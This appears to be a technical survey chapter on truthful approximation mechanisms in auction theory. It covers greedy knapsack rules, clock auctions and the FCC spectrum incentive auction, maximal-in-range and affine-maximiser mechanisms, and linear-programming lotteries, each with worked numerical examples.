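In a knapsack auction, the seller has a fixed capacity and each bidder needs a known amount of it. Markakis, in *Truthful Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization*, gives the example of advertisers competing for the half-time break of a football final. Finding the best set of winners is NP-hard, but a simple greedy rule has a ratio of 2:

1. Rank the bidders by value per unit of capacity.
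2. Accept them in that order until one does not fit.
3. Compare the total value of the accepted bidders with the single highest bid, and choose whichever is larger.

Without the final comparison, the ratio is unbounded. If one bidder offers 2 for one second and another offers 100 for all 100 seconds, the first two steps accept only the first bidder. The ratio of 2 holds because OPT cannot exceed the value of the accepted bidders plus that of the first bidder who did not fit, so the better of the two options is worth at least half of OPT.

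The rule is also monotone. If an accepted bidder raises their bid, the accepted group stays the same and its total grows by at least as much as the highest bid does. If a bidder who wins as the highest bidder raises their bid, they remain the highest, and the accepted group can overtake them only if they have joined it.

Suppose 60 seconds are for sale. X offers 60 for 30 seconds, Y offers 36 for 20 seconds and Z offers 30 for 20 seconds. The rule accepts X and Y, which leaves 10 seconds, too few for Z. To win, X and Y must each stay ahead of Z's offer of 1.50 per second, so X pays 45 for its 30 seconds and Y pays 30 for its 20.

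Without incentives, one can get within 1 + ε of OPT for any ε > 0, in time polynomial in the number of bidders and 1/ε. The standard scheme rounds every value down to a multiple of a small unit and then solves the rounded problem exactly. Markakis notes that it is not monotone. The reason is that the unit is proportional to the highest bid, so the highest bidder can change how the scheme rounds everyone else. Suppose there are 12 units of capacity, six bidders, and a rounding unit of one tenth of the highest bid (ε = 0.6):

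| Bidders | Capacity needed | Value | Rounded, if bidder 1 bids 10 | Rounded, if bidder 1 bids 10.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 each | 5 each | 5 each | 4 each |
| 4 and 5 | 4 each | 6.5 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 |

When bidder 1 bids 10, bidders 1, 2 and 3 have a rounded total of 20 and beat bidders 4, 5 and 6, who have 19. When bidder 1 bids 10.10, the first group's rounded total falls to 18 and the group loses.

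*Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design* (Briest, Krysta and Vöcking, 2011) gives a general way to build monotone schemes from exact algorithms that are fast when the numbers are small. It applies to the knapsack and to problems such as scheduling jobs with deadlines. For the knapsack, the remedy is to fix the rounding units in advance. For each power of two, 2ᵏ, the scheme caps all bids at 2ᵏ⁺¹, rounds them down to multiples of ε2ᵏ/n, and finds the best set of winners. It then chooses the set with the highest rounded total across all powers. A higher bid can raise only the totals of sets that contain the bidder, so a winner who bids more still wins. For the largest power of two that does not exceed the highest bid, the cap has no effect and rounding loses at most ε·OPT in total, so the chosen set is worth at least (1 − ε)·OPT. Only about log(n/ε) powers of two matter,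 so the scheme is fast.

*On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2023) extends this guarantee to all sales of identical units in which each bidder has one private number and bidders with higher numbers gain more from extra units. It also shows that the guarantee depends on the objective being welfare. For an artificial objective, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of 2, but under standard complexity assumptions no truthful polynomial-time mechanism achieves any finite ratio.

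The same principle works for goods other than items or capacity. In *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) let people bid for a correct prediction about themselves and train the classifier to give higher bids more weight. This rule is monotone, so threshold payments make it truthful.

### Clock auctions

Bidders do not have to report their number in a clock auction. The auctioneer offers each bidder a price and gradually makes it worse for them, and bidders drop out when the price no longer suits them. When the auctioneer is buying, prices fall, and a seller who is still in when their price stops falling sells at the last price they accepted. That price is the seller's threshold payment, which in a purchase is the highest value the seller could have had and still won.

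*Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2019) illustrates this with three television stations and one channel. The two outer stations can share the channel, but the middle one interferes with both. Suppose the outer stations value staying on air at 3 and 4, and the middle one at 10. The best outcome is to keep the middle station and buy out the other two, losing 7 in value. The auctioneer offers each outer station a price q to go off air, and offers the middle station 2q because it interferes with twice as many others. The auctioneer then lowers q. When q reaches 5, the middle station drops out and takes the channel. The outer stations no longer fit, so their prices freeze at 5 and the auctioneer pays 10 in total. VCG would pay them 6 and 7.

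The clock does not always find the best outcome. If the second outer station's value is 6 instead of 4, buying out the outer stations is still best and loses a value of 9. But that station drops out when q reaches 6. The middle station then no longer fits, so it sells for 12 and the auction loses a value of 10. If every set of k stations could share the available channels, a clock that offered everyone the same price would keep the k most valuable stations, which is optimal.

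Bidders can more easily see that honesty is their best strategy in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid auction. A station that refuses a price above its value does not sell, and one that accepts a price below its value can end up selling at a loss, since prices never rise. Departing from honesty therefore gives at best zero, which is the worst result of being honest. Economists call such an honest strategy obviously dominant. In a sealed second-price auction, honesty is dominant but not obviously so, because a bid above one's value might win at a good price while an honest bid might win nothing. Milgrom and Segal cite laboratory experiments in which bidders often failed to bid honestly in sealed second-price auctions but did so when the price rose openly.

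Not every monotone rule can run as a clock auction. A clock auction rejects bidders one by one, irrevocably, until the remaining bidders can all win together. The greedy rule for single-minded bidders instead accepts the most attractive bids first. It has threshold payments, but Milgrom and Segal note that no version of it makes truthful bidding obviously dominant.

### The FCC incentive auction

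The largest test of these ideas is the incentive auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran between March 2016 and April 2017 to move radio spectrum from television to mobile internet. Mobile operators need large continuous blocks of spectrum, so any station inside a block could have held out for a very high price. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, describe how Congress solved this in 2012 by guaranteeing each station its coverage area but not its channel. The FCC could then move a station that refused to sell and buy out another one nearby. The auction cleared 14 channels in the UHF band, the main television band. The FCC paid stations 10.05 billion dollars and sold mobile licences for 19.8 billion dollars.

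Each station's offer was a base price multiplied by a score that reflected its audience and the number of stations it interfered with. The base price started at 900 and fell by about 5% per round. Before lowering a station's offer, the FCC's software checked whether the station could still fit on the remaining channels alongside the stations that had dropped out. If it couldn't fit, the offer froze and the station became a provisional seller.

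In the FCC's auction to buy back broadcast licences, checking whether a station still fits in the remaining channels is NP-hard, and the auction needed about 75,000 such checks. If the software found no answer within a minute, the FCC assumed the station did not fit. This could make the FCC pay more than necessary, but it gave no station a reason to lie. VCG is less robust to such errors, because each VCG price is the difference between two totals. Milgrom and Segal calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one total would shift a price by 20 times the average station's value.

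Measuring how close such an auction comes to the optimum requires a problem small enough to solve exactly. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) used 202 stations in and around New York City, with values drawn from a statistical model. Milgrom and Segal, who took part in that work, report that in five simulations the clock auction removed stations whose total value was 0.8% to 10% above the minimum, and 5% above on average. It also paid stations 14% to 30% less than VCG. VCG took more than 90 days of processor time per run, and the clock auction took an hour and a half. The results are encouraging, but they come from only five runs in one region and assume that every station has a separate owner and bids honestly.

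Nobody can compute the optimum for the whole country, so national simulations can only compare designs with each other. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, drew station values from two models, one from earlier economic research and one fitted to the bids the FCC published after the auction. For each set of values, they simulated the auction with and without a design change, usually with 50 sets per comparison. They measured cost (total payments to stations) and value loss (the total value of the stations removed). They did not use the value of the stations that stay on air, because it is close to 100% of the total even when an auction removes far more stations than necessary.

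The quality of the feasibility checker mattered greatly. Replacing the FCC's custom software with the best off-the-shelf alternative raised both cost and value loss by 22% to 45% on average, depending on the setting, and the custom software did better in every run. A small difference in success rate had a large effect in the earlier simulations in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017), where the custom software solved 99.9% of the checks and a simple checker solved 98.0%. The simple checker led to 3.6 times the cost and 2.9 times the value loss. More computing time would have helped little by 2016, since results changed by about 1% when Newman and colleagues gave the custom software up to an hour per round.

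The FCC's method of deciding how many channels to clear was costly. It first aimed to clear 126 MHz, but at the end of the first stage its offers to stations totalled 86 billion dollars, and mobile operators bid only 23 billion. The FCC reduced the target three times and ended at 84 MHz. Stations that dropped out early stayed out, even when this no longer suited the smaller target. In simulations with stations in all bands, four stages cost 19% to 50% more than starting at the right target and lost 14% to 26% more value. Newman and colleagues found that running the sale to mobile operators first, and stopping the purchase as soon as its cost exceeded the revenue, would have avoided nearly all of the extra cost and lost value.

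The real auction also broke the single-parameter assumption, in part by letting a UHF station accept a smaller payment to move to the less desirable VHF band. A station with this option has separate values for the two bands, so one threshold no longer describes its choice, and honest bidding is no longer obviously dominant. The FCC's published data show that only 13% of bids to move to the upper VHF channels succeeded, compared with 52% of bids to move to the lower ones. Some stations might therefore have done better by asking to move before it was their best option at current prices. In simulations by Newman and colleagues, leaving out the VHF option raised the cost by 23% to 32% and the value loss by 5% to 12%. But they had to assume that stations chose their best current offer in each round, because no one has worked out how stations should bid.

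Second, some owners had several stations. Suppose three stations with values of 10, 4 and 3 compete for one channel, and the opening price is 20. If they have separate owners, the first drops out when the price falls to 10, and the other two sell for 10 each. If one owner has the first two stations, it can withdraw the first at the opening price. The second then sells for 20 instead of 10, and the first stays on air, as before. Newman and colleagues cite regional simulations by Doraszelski and others, which suggest that the FCC could have limited the damage by restricting which stations these owners could enter. According to Milgrom and Segal, the problem grew after the design was mostly complete, as investors bought several stations in the same markets.

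## Exact optimisation over a restricted set of allocations

For bidders who may have any valuation, VCG payments are truthful only if the algorithm is maximal in range, meaning that it always picks the welfare-maximising allocation from a fixed set. A designer can build such a mechanism by choosing a set of allocations small enough to search completely and running an exact VCG auction on it. The best deterministic truthful mechanisms known for combinatorial auctions are all built this way.

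### Why truthfulness and IR carry over

Before seeing any report, the auctioneer fixes a set R of allocations, called the range. The mechanism picks the allocation (S₁, …, Sₙ) in R with the highest total reported value and charges bidder i

pᵢ = max over T in R of Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(Tⱼ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(Sⱼ)

This is the VCG formula with OPT₋ᵢ replaced by the others' best total within R. The mechanism is an exact VCG auction over R, so the earlier proof that VCG is DSIC still applies. Payments are still never negative because the chosen allocation is itself in R. Only IR needs a new argument, since R may not contain an allocation that gives bidder i nothing. A truthful bidder's utility is the best total in R with their value included, minus the best total in R with it excluded, and this is at least 0 because values are never negative.

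The smallest useful range contains only the allocations that give everything to one bidder. In the running example, A bids 10 for a, B bids 19 for the pair and C bids 8 for b. B wins and pays 10, and the welfare of 19 is optimal. Exact VCG would charge B 18, because A and C could have won together, but this range has no allocation that serves both. If C's value rises to 12, OPT becomes 22, but the mechanism still sells both items to B, now for 12, and its welfare stays at 19.

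The range must not depend on the reports. In the original example, greedy picks the best allocation among those in which the bidder with the highest value per item wins. Each search is exact, but A's bid determines whether the algorithm searches the allocations in which A wins or those in which B wins, which is why A gains by bidding 9 instead of 10 under the VCG formula. The auctioneer may still use the reports to search a fixed range faster, or choose the range at random before anyone reports.

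### The grand bundle or one item each

Giving all the items to one bidder achieves a ratio of min(n, m). *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions with Complement-Free Bidders* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, 2010) achieves a ratio of order √m for subadditive bidders, and therefore also for XOS and submodular ones. Its range also includes the allocations in which every bidder gets at most one item. Each bidder reports only m + 1 values, and finding the best way to hand out single items is a matching problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

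To prove the ratio, we split the bidders in an optimal allocation into those who receive at least √m items and those who receive fewer.

- There are at most √m bidders with large bundles, so one of them has at least a 1/√m share of the group's total value. Giving that bidder all the items achieves at least this much.
- A bidder with a small bundle values some single item in it at no less than 1/√m of the whole bundle, because a subadditive bidder's values for the separate items add up to at least the value of the bundle. Giving each of these bidders their best item from their own bundle achieves at least 1/√m of the group's total value.

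One of the two groups has at least half of OPT, so the ratio is at most 2√m. The ratio can be as bad as √m. Suppose there are 100 items and 10 bidders, and each bidder wants a separate set of 10 items and values each of them at 1. OPT is 100, but the mechanism reaches only 10, whether it gives one bidder everything or each bidder one item. The proof fails with complements. If 50 bidders each want a separate pair of items, single items are worthless, and the mechanism serves only one bidder.

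### Blocks of identical units

When the m items are identical, a bidder's valuation depends only on the number of units, and a fast mechanism should take time polynomial in the number of digits of m. Dobzinski and Nisan divide the units into n² equal blocks, plus one smaller bundle for any left over, and allocate only whole blocks. With 5 bidders and 1,000 units, there are 25 blocks of 40. Each bidder reports 25 values, and would still report about 25 if there were a billion units. The auctioneer finds the best allocation by dynamic programming, working out the best use of each number of blocks for the first bidder, then for the first two, and so on.

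The approximation ratio is 2. In an optimal allocation of the 1,000 units, some bidder gets at least 200. If that bidder contributes at least half of OPT, giving them all the units achieves at least half of OPT. Otherwise, the other bidders contribute more than half of OPT, and they keep their full value if we take away the first bidder's units and round every other bidder's quantity up to whole blocks. Rounding up takes fewer than 40 extra units for each of the four other bidders, so the 200 units are enough.

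No fast mechanism of this type achieves an approximation ratio better than 2. Suppose there are two bidders and the range leaves out the split of 300 and 700 units. If bidder 1 values 300 or more units at 1, bidder 2 values 700 or more at 1, and smaller quantities are worthless to both, OPT is 2 and every allocation in the range has a welfare of at most 1. A mechanism with a ratio better than 2 must therefore include every way of splitting all the units in its range, which makes it exact. Nisan and Segal proved that exact optimisation needs communication proportional to m, even with two bidders. Dobzinski and Dughmi avoid this limit by using a range of lotteries over allocations, as described in the next section.

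If the valuations are more restricted, better ranges exist:

| Valuations | Range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any | whole blocks of about m/n² units | 2 |
| Subadditive | quantities are powers of 4/3, and one bidder gets the rest | 4/3, plus an arbitrarily small loss when there are many bidders |
| Each bidder lists values for k quantities | any quantities for t bidders, whole blocks for the others | 1 + 1/t |
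| Each extra unit is worth no more than the last | whole blocks of about εm/n² units | 1/(1 − ε) |

In the subadditive case, the analysis pairs bidders by the size of their optimal bundles. The half with the higher total value keep at least their full quantities, and their partners give up about half of theirs. The partners hold at most half of OPT and lose at most half of that value, so at least three quarters of OPT remains. The range is small because even with a million units there are only about 48 powers of 4/3.

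The mechanism in the third row comes close to OPT, but its running time rises steeply as the ratio approaches 1. It tries every group of t bidders and every combination of quantities they listed. With 20 bidders who list five quantities each, a ratio of 1.25 (t = 4) takes about 3 million combinations, and a ratio of 1.11 (t = 9) takes more than 300 billion. Dobzinski and Nisan show why this growth is hard to avoid. If the range omits even one way of splitting all the units among n bidders, there are valuations for which the mechanism serves n − 1 bidders when it could have served all n. A scheme whose running time was polynomial in 1/ε could set ε below 1/n and still run in polynomial time. Its range would then have to contain every such split, so it would solve an NP-hard problem exactly.

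The last row comes from *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák, 2022). The bidder with the most units gives up at most a fraction ε of them to round everyone else up. If each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, this bidder loses at most a fraction ε of their value. All bidders report at once, so the mechanism is DSIC.

### A few distinct goods

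Krysta, Telelis and Ventre (2015), in *Mechanisms for Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions with a Few Distinct Goods*, extend the block method to a fixed number d of goods with many units each, such as identical spectrum licences in each of a few regions. For general valuations, the ratio becomes d + 1. For each good, they single out the bidder with the most units in the optimal allocation, which gives at most d bidders. If these bidders account for at least d/(d + 1) of OPT, one of them has at least OPT/(d + 1), and giving that bidder every unit achieves the ratio. Otherwise, the remaining bidders have more than OPT/(d + 1), and the units of the largest holders are enough to round the others up to whole blocks. It is open whether d + 1 is the best ratio for this method, since the only known lower bound is 2, which already holds for one good.

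For submodular bidders, Krysta and colleagues get within a factor of 1 + ε of OPT. For bidders who list the bundles they want, a much faster mechanism does at least as well as OPT but may oversell each good by a factor of 1 + ε. In one example with four units of each of two goods, only one bidder can be served without overselling, for a welfare of at most 5. With a very loose tolerance, the mechanism serves two bidders for a welfare of 8, handing out six units of one good and five of the other. A seller with spare stock may accept this. Some overselling is unavoidable at that speed unless P = NP, because with two or more goods, no approximation scheme without overselling runs in time polynomial in 1/ε.

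### How much communication buys

With distinct items and general valuations, a mechanism can group the items into chunks and sell only whole chunks. With γ chunks, a bidder can receive at most 2^γ bundles and so needs to report only about 2^γ values. Holzman and colleagues showed in 2004 that a single division into γ equal chunks has a ratio of m/√γ. Such a division does badly when valuable items end up in the same chunk. If the chunks are {a, b} and {c, d}, a bidder who wants a and another who wants b cannot both win.

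*Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) improves the ratio to m/γ by using many divisions at once. For example, adding the chunks {a, c} and {b, d} lets both bidders win. A random division into r chunks puts r given items into different chunks with probability r!/rʳ, which is about 0.04% for ten items. A list of divisions whose length is exponential in r can therefore include, for every set of r items, one that separates them.

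The proof again starts from an optimal allocation. Fewer than m/(2γ) bidders receive more than 2γ items each, so giving every item to the one with the highest value achieves at least 2γ/m of their total value. The other bidders fit into at most m/(2γ) groups that hold no more than 4γ items each. With chunks for r = 4γ, for any one group, some division separates its items, so the range contains an allocation that gives everyone in the group their bundle from the optimal allocation. The group with the highest value has at least 2γ/m of the total value of all the groups. Either the bidders with more than 2γ items or the remaining bidders have at least half of OPT, so the mechanism achieves at least γ/m of OPT.

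For subadditive, XOS and submodular bidders, Qiu and Weinberg achieve an approximation ratio of √(m/γ). They divide the items into about √(m/γ) buckets, restrict each bidder to one bucket, and use the chunk method inside each bucket. The range also includes the allocations that give every item to one bidder. By subadditivity, a bidder's optimal bundle is worth at most the sum of the values of its parts in the different buckets, so some matching of bidders to buckets keeps enough of the value.

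When γ is of order log m, communication is polynomial in m and the ratios are of order m/log m for general valuations and √(m/log m) for the three narrower classes. With 1,024 items, and ignoring constant factors, these ratios are about 102 and 10, compared with 32 for √m. Doubling γ halves the ratio for general valuations but squares the communication.

Qiu and Weinberg also proved that no choice of range does better for general valuations by more than a constant factor. Suppose the items are divided into 2m/γ sets of γ/2 items, and each set is worth 1 to a different bidder, who wants only that set. To achieve a ratio of m/γ, the mechanism must serve at least two of these bidders, however the items are divided. A counting argument then shows that for some pair of bidders and some set of roughly γ items, the range contains every way of dividing those items between the two. The mechanism therefore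 solves a two-bidder auction of those items exactly, which takes communication exponential in γ. For submodular bidders, their lower bound with polynomial communication is √m/log m, so a gap of √log m remains. Closing it with a better mechanism would require several rounds of communication and questions richer than value queries, which no existing mechanism of this kind uses.

A practical weakness of the chunk mechanisms is that Qiu and Weinberg know of no fast way to construct the list of divisions explicitly. A random list works with high probability, and the auctioneer draws it before the bidders report, so bidders still have no reason to lie.

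### Why these mechanisms still hold the record

According to Rubinstein and Singla, √m was the best known approximation ratio for deterministic truthful mechanisms with complement-free bidders for nearly two decades, until Qiu and Weinberg improved it slightly. Qiu and Weinberg note that no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication has beaten the best maximal-in-range mechanism known at the time.

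One reason to optimise exactly over a fixed set of allocations is that truthfulness is hard to achieve in other ways. Each bidder must face prices that depend only on the others' reports, and the bundles they choose at those prices must never overlap. Optimising over a fixed set guarantees both. Posting prices and letting bidders choose in turn also guarantees both, but a deterministic seller who knows nothing about the values may set prices so high that nobody buys, or so low that the first bidder takes items that others value far more.

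Qiu showed in 2026 that m/γ is optimal, up to constant factors, among all deterministic DSIC mechanisms that are IR and make no positive transfers. The question is still open for mechanisms that are only truthful, and a later section covers what is known about them.

### Affine maximisers

A designer can also favour some bidders or outcomes. An affine maximiser gives each bidder a positive weight cᵢ and each allocation a bonus b(S), and picks the allocation in its range with the highest value of

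b(S) + Σ cᵢwᵢ(Sᵢ)

Bidder i's payment is 1/cᵢ times the weighted loss that their presence causes the others, including any change in the bonus. Bidder i's utility is then the weighted total divided by cᵢ, minus a term that bidder i cannot affect, so the earlier proofs of truthfulness and IR still apply.

Suppose the seller in the original example wants to favour small buyers and gives A and C a weight of 1.1 each. Their weighted total is 1.1 × 18 = 19.8, which beats B's 19. A wins as long as 1.1 times the sum of A's and C's bids exceeds 19, so A pays 19/1.1 − 8 ≈ 9.27. Similarly, C pays about 7.27. The weights reduce welfare by 1, from 19 to 18.

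An affine maximiser's weights and bonuses cannot improve the worst-case ratio, because a maximal-in-range mechanism already picks the allocation with the highest welfare in the same range. They do not reduce communication either. Qiu and Weinberg show this by multiplying each bidder's values by K/cᵢ for a very large K. The weights then cancel and the bonuses become negligible, so the affine maximiser returns the allocation in its range with the highest ordinary welfare. It can therefore implement the maximal-in-range mechanism with the same amount of communication.

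### What Roberts' theorem covers

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that in some settings the choice rule must be an affine maximiser. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) states this result for deterministic DSIC mechanisms that can produce every outcome, when there are at least three outcomes and each participant's value for each outcome can be any real number.

Auctions do not meet these conditions, since a bidder cares only about their own bundle and never values extra items negatively, so other truthful rules are possible. When each bidder wants one known bundle, greedy with threshold payments is truthful. In the running example, B wins under greedy only if half of B's bid exceeds both A's bid and C's bid, whereas an affine maximiser would compare B's bid with a weighted sum of the other two. The theorem can also fail when values are bounded. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*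 (2010) describes a truthful rule for two participants and three outcomes, with all values between 0 and 1, that is not an affine maximiser.

For identical units, researchers know more about which truthful mechanisms exist besides affine maximisers. *Multi-Unit Auctions* (2010) constructs truthful mechanisms for two bidders that are not affine maximisers and come within a factor of 1 + ε of OPT, but they need far too much communication to be practical. It also shows that the options are limited for scalable mechanisms, which choose the same allocation when all values are multiplied by the same number. With two units and two bidders, every scalable truthful mechanism with a ratio below 2 belongs to a single family with a few adjustable parameters. If exact optimisation is computationally hard, then achieving a ratio below 2 with a scalable truthful mechanism is hard too.

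*A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) defines a less favourable setting, a variant of the sale of identical units in which every truthful deterministic mechanism with at least three possible outcomes is an affine maximiser. If the mechanism's range omits even one allocation, its approximation ratio is unbounded. A bounded ratio therefore requires exact optimisation, which needs communication proportional to the number of units. If the bidders were honest, a fast algorithm could get within a factor of 1 + ε of OPT.

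## Lotteries over allocations built from a linear program

For general valuations, no mechanism that optimises exactly over a fixed set of allocations with polynomial communication has a ratio better than the order of m/log m. A randomised mechanism can reach √m, the best ratio possible even when bidders cooperate. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, by Lavi and Swamy, gives a general method for turning an approximation algorithm, which need not be truthful, into a lottery over allocations that is truthful in expectation, IR in every outcome and has the same ratio. The algorithm's ratio must hold relative to the optimum of a linear program in which the auctioneer may sell fractions of bundles.

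### From a fractional solution to a lottery

Suppose three items, a, b and c, are for sale. Bidder 1 wants a and b and values the pair at 4. Bidder 2 wants b and c, bidder 3 wants a and c, and each values their pair at 3. Everyone knows who wants which pair, so only the values are private. Any two of the pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win, and OPT is 4.

The auctioneer starts by solving the linear program. If x(i, S) is the fraction of bundle S that bidder i receives, the program maximises

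Σ vᵢ(S)·x(i, S)

Each bidder's fractions must sum to at most 1, and so must the fractions of all bundles that contain a given item. Every actual allocation meets these constraints with fractions of 0 and 1, so the program's optimal value, LP, is at least OPT. In the example, the optimal fractional solution x* gives each bidder a fraction 1/2 of their pair, and LP is 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5.

Next, the auctioneer computes VCG payments for x*, using the linear program for all total values. Without bidder 1, the others could get a total value of 3, which they also get in x*, so p₁ is 0. Without bidder 2, the others could get 4, but they get 3.5 in x*, so p₂ is 0.5. By the same calculation, p₃ is 0.5. If the auctioneer could sell half a pair and bidders valued it at half the value of the whole pair, this would be an exact VCG mechanism, and therefore DSIC and IR.

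To get back to real allocations, the auctioneer divides both x* and the payments by the integrality gap α, the largest possible ratio of LP to OPT. With these three pairs, α is 3/2, the ratio when all three values are equal. Each bidder's half becomes a third, and the payments become 0, 1/3 and 1/3. The auctioneer then finds a lottery over real allocations in which each bidder receives each bundle with exactly the probability given by x*/α. In the example, each bidder wins with probability 1/3. Without the division, the three probabilities would sum to 1.5, and no such lottery would exist.

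The program has a variable for each pair of bidder and bundle, which is too many to write down unless each bidder wants only a few bundles. The auctioneer can instead solve the dual program, which has one price for each item and one utility level for each bidder. Its constraints require that no bundle gives a bidder more utility at these prices than that bidder's level, and a demand query finds the bundle that violates this most. Blumrosen and Nisan showed that polynomially many demand queries are enough. Since bidders then respond over several rounds, truthful answers are a best response only if the others also answer according to some valuation.

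### Why honesty pays, and why nobody loses

The lottery gives bidder i an expected value of exactly vᵢ(x*)/α at an expected price of pᵢ/α, so

expected utility = [vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ]/α

The term in brackets is the bidder's utility in the fractional VCG mechanism, which the bidder maximises by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. Since α is the same for all reports, truthful reporting also maximises the bidder's expected utility from the lottery. As *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) points out, this is enough only if bidders are risk-neutral.

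The expected welfare is LP/α, which is at least OPT/α. In the example it is 10/3 ≈ 3.33, or OPT/1.2.

The auctioneer still has to decide what to charge after the draw. Charging the expected price in every outcome would be truthful in expectation, but bidder 2 would pay 1/3 even after losing, which happens two thirds of the time. Lavi and Swamy instead charge in proportion to the value received, as in the conversion from interim to ex post IR in the first section. If the draw gives bidder i the bundle Sᵢ, the payment is

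vᵢ(Sᵢ) · pᵢ/vᵢ(x*)

where the values are the reported ones. The fraction pᵢ/vᵢ(x*) is at most 1, because the fractional mechanism is IR. For bidder 2, the fraction is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so bidder 2 pays 1 after winning and nothing after losing. The same goes for bidder 3, and bidder 1 wins for free.

Bidder 2 cannot improve on this by lying. Any bid between 1 and 7 gives the same 1/3 chance of winning at the same price of 1. A bid below 1 never wins. If bidder 2 bids above 7, the program gives them the whole pair. They then win with probability 2/3, but when they win they pay 4 for items worth 3.

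### How an approximation algorithm supplies the lottery

The method requires an algorithm that, for any valuations, finds an integral allocation worth at least LP/α. The existence of such an algorithm implies that the integrality gap is at most α and that the lottery exists.

Suppose that no lottery over real allocations matched x*/α. By linear-programming duality, we could then assign a weight to each bundle in x* such that x*/α has a higher total weight than every real allocation. But with these weights as the valuations, the algorithm returns a real allocation whose weight is at least 1/α times the program's optimum for those weights, and therefore at least the weight of x*/α, which is a contradiction. If some weights are negative, the auctioneer replaces them with 0 before running the algorithm and then removes those bundles from the result, which is still a valid allocation.

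The proof also gives a way to compute the lottery. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique for linear programs, searches for weights of this kind. For each candidate, the approximation algorithm returns an allocation that rules it out. After polynomially many steps no candidates are left, and some lottery over the returned allocations matches x*/α in expectation. A small linear program then finds the probabilities.

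The lottery's winning probabilities must equal x*/α exactly. If some bidders won more often, their expected utility would no longer be a fixed fraction of their utility in the fractional mechanism, and they might gain by lying. When a lottery gives a bidder too high a chance of winning a bundle, the auctioneer can correct this by sometimes withholding it.

The algorithm must work for any weights, even if the bidders' valuations belong to a narrow class. Lavi and Swamy point out that a known algorithm with a ratio of 2 for submodular bidders cannot be used, because the weights that arise in the search need not be submodular. The general method therefore achieves a ratio of only √m for subadditive bidders. *Truthfulness via Proxies* (2010) avoids the problem by rounding the fractional solution directly, and achieves a ratio of order log m/log log m for subadditive bidders with polynomial communication.

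For the same reason, α can be as low as 3/2 in the example only because everyone knows which pairs the bidders want. If the bundles were private, α would have to cover all valuations over three items. Suppose one bidder values any set containing a, or both b and c, at 1, and another values any set containing a and another item at 1. No allocation satisfies both, so OPT is 1, but the linear program's optimum is 5/3. α would therefore have to be at least 5/3, so each bidder in the original example would win with probability at most 0.3, and the expected welfare would be at most 3.

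### The ratios

For m distinct items, the method gives a ratio of order √m. If there are B copies of each item and no bidder wants more than one copy, the ratio falls to order m^(1/(B+1)). Ignoring constant factors, with 1,000 items this is about 32 for one copy, 10 for two and 5.6 for three. Once the number of copies is a large enough multiple of log m, the ratio is 1 + ε. Lavi and Swamy note that these ratios match what polynomial-time algorithms can achieve when bidders are honest. Later mechanisms achieve a ratio of order √m and are universally truthful.

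For identical units, an algorithm that extends the greedy knapsack rule to bidders who value several quantities gives a ratio of 2. The integrality gap is close to 2. If 100 units are for sale and two bidders each want 51 of them and value that bundle at 1, the linear program can sell fractions of the bundles for a total value of 100/51 ≈ 1.96, while OPT is 1.

The method also covers networks, where the items are links and each bidder wants a path between two points. If everyone knows the end points, a bidder's value depends only on whether they get any path between them. The lottery then has to match only each bidder's total chance of getting a path, which is easier. For planar networks in which every link can carry at least two paths, this lowers the ratio to the order of log m.

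### What the scaling costs

Dividing by α reduces welfare even when the problem is easy. If bidder 2's value in the example rises to 8, the program gives bidder 2 the whole pair, which is also the optimal real allocation. The mechanism still leaves all three items unsold a third of the time, so expected welfare is 5.33 instead of 8. In an auction of 1,000 items with general valuations, α is about 32, so even a bidder with no rivals would get their bundle only about 3% of the time.

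To keep the mechanism truthful, the auctioneer must apply the division even when the fractional solution is already a real allocation. Suppose bidder 2's value is 6. An honest bid wins a third of the time at a price of 1, for an expected utility of 5/3. If bidder 2 bid 8 instead, the program would choose a real allocation, and without the division bidder 2 would win for certain at a price of 4, for a utility of 2.

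### Faster decompositions

The ellipsoid method takes polynomial time but is slow in practice. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Elbassioni, Mehlhorn and Ramezani, 2014) replaces it with a simple loop that keeps a weight on each bundle in x* and runs the approximation algorithm on these weights. The loop then lowers the weights of the bundles that the algorithm allocated, so that later runs favour bundles still short of their target probability.

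If x* contains s bundles, the loop needs about s·ln s/ε² runs of the algorithm, and the ratio gets worse by a factor of 1 + 4ε. With 100 bundles, ε = 0.1 takes about 46,000 runs and makes the ratio 40% worse, while ε = 0.01 takes about 4.6 million runs and makes it 4% worse. The mechanism stays exactly truthful in expectation, because the lottery matches a slightly smaller multiple of x* exactly. *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* (2014) independently describes a similar method that needs on the order of s²/ε² runs. Both methods first find a lottery close to the target and then correct it. *Mechanism Design via Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition* (2015) combines the two steps into one.

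Solving the linear program can also be slow. If the auctioneer solves it only approximately, truthfulness and IR become approximate too. In the version by Elbassioni and colleagues, an honest bidder avoids a loss with probability 1 − ε₀, and honesty maximises expected utility up to a factor of 1 − ε₀. Their proof requires the solution's error to be of order ε₀⁵/n⁴. For ten bidders and ε₀ = 0.1, this is one part in a billion, up to a constant factor.

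### Optimising over a fixed set of lotteries

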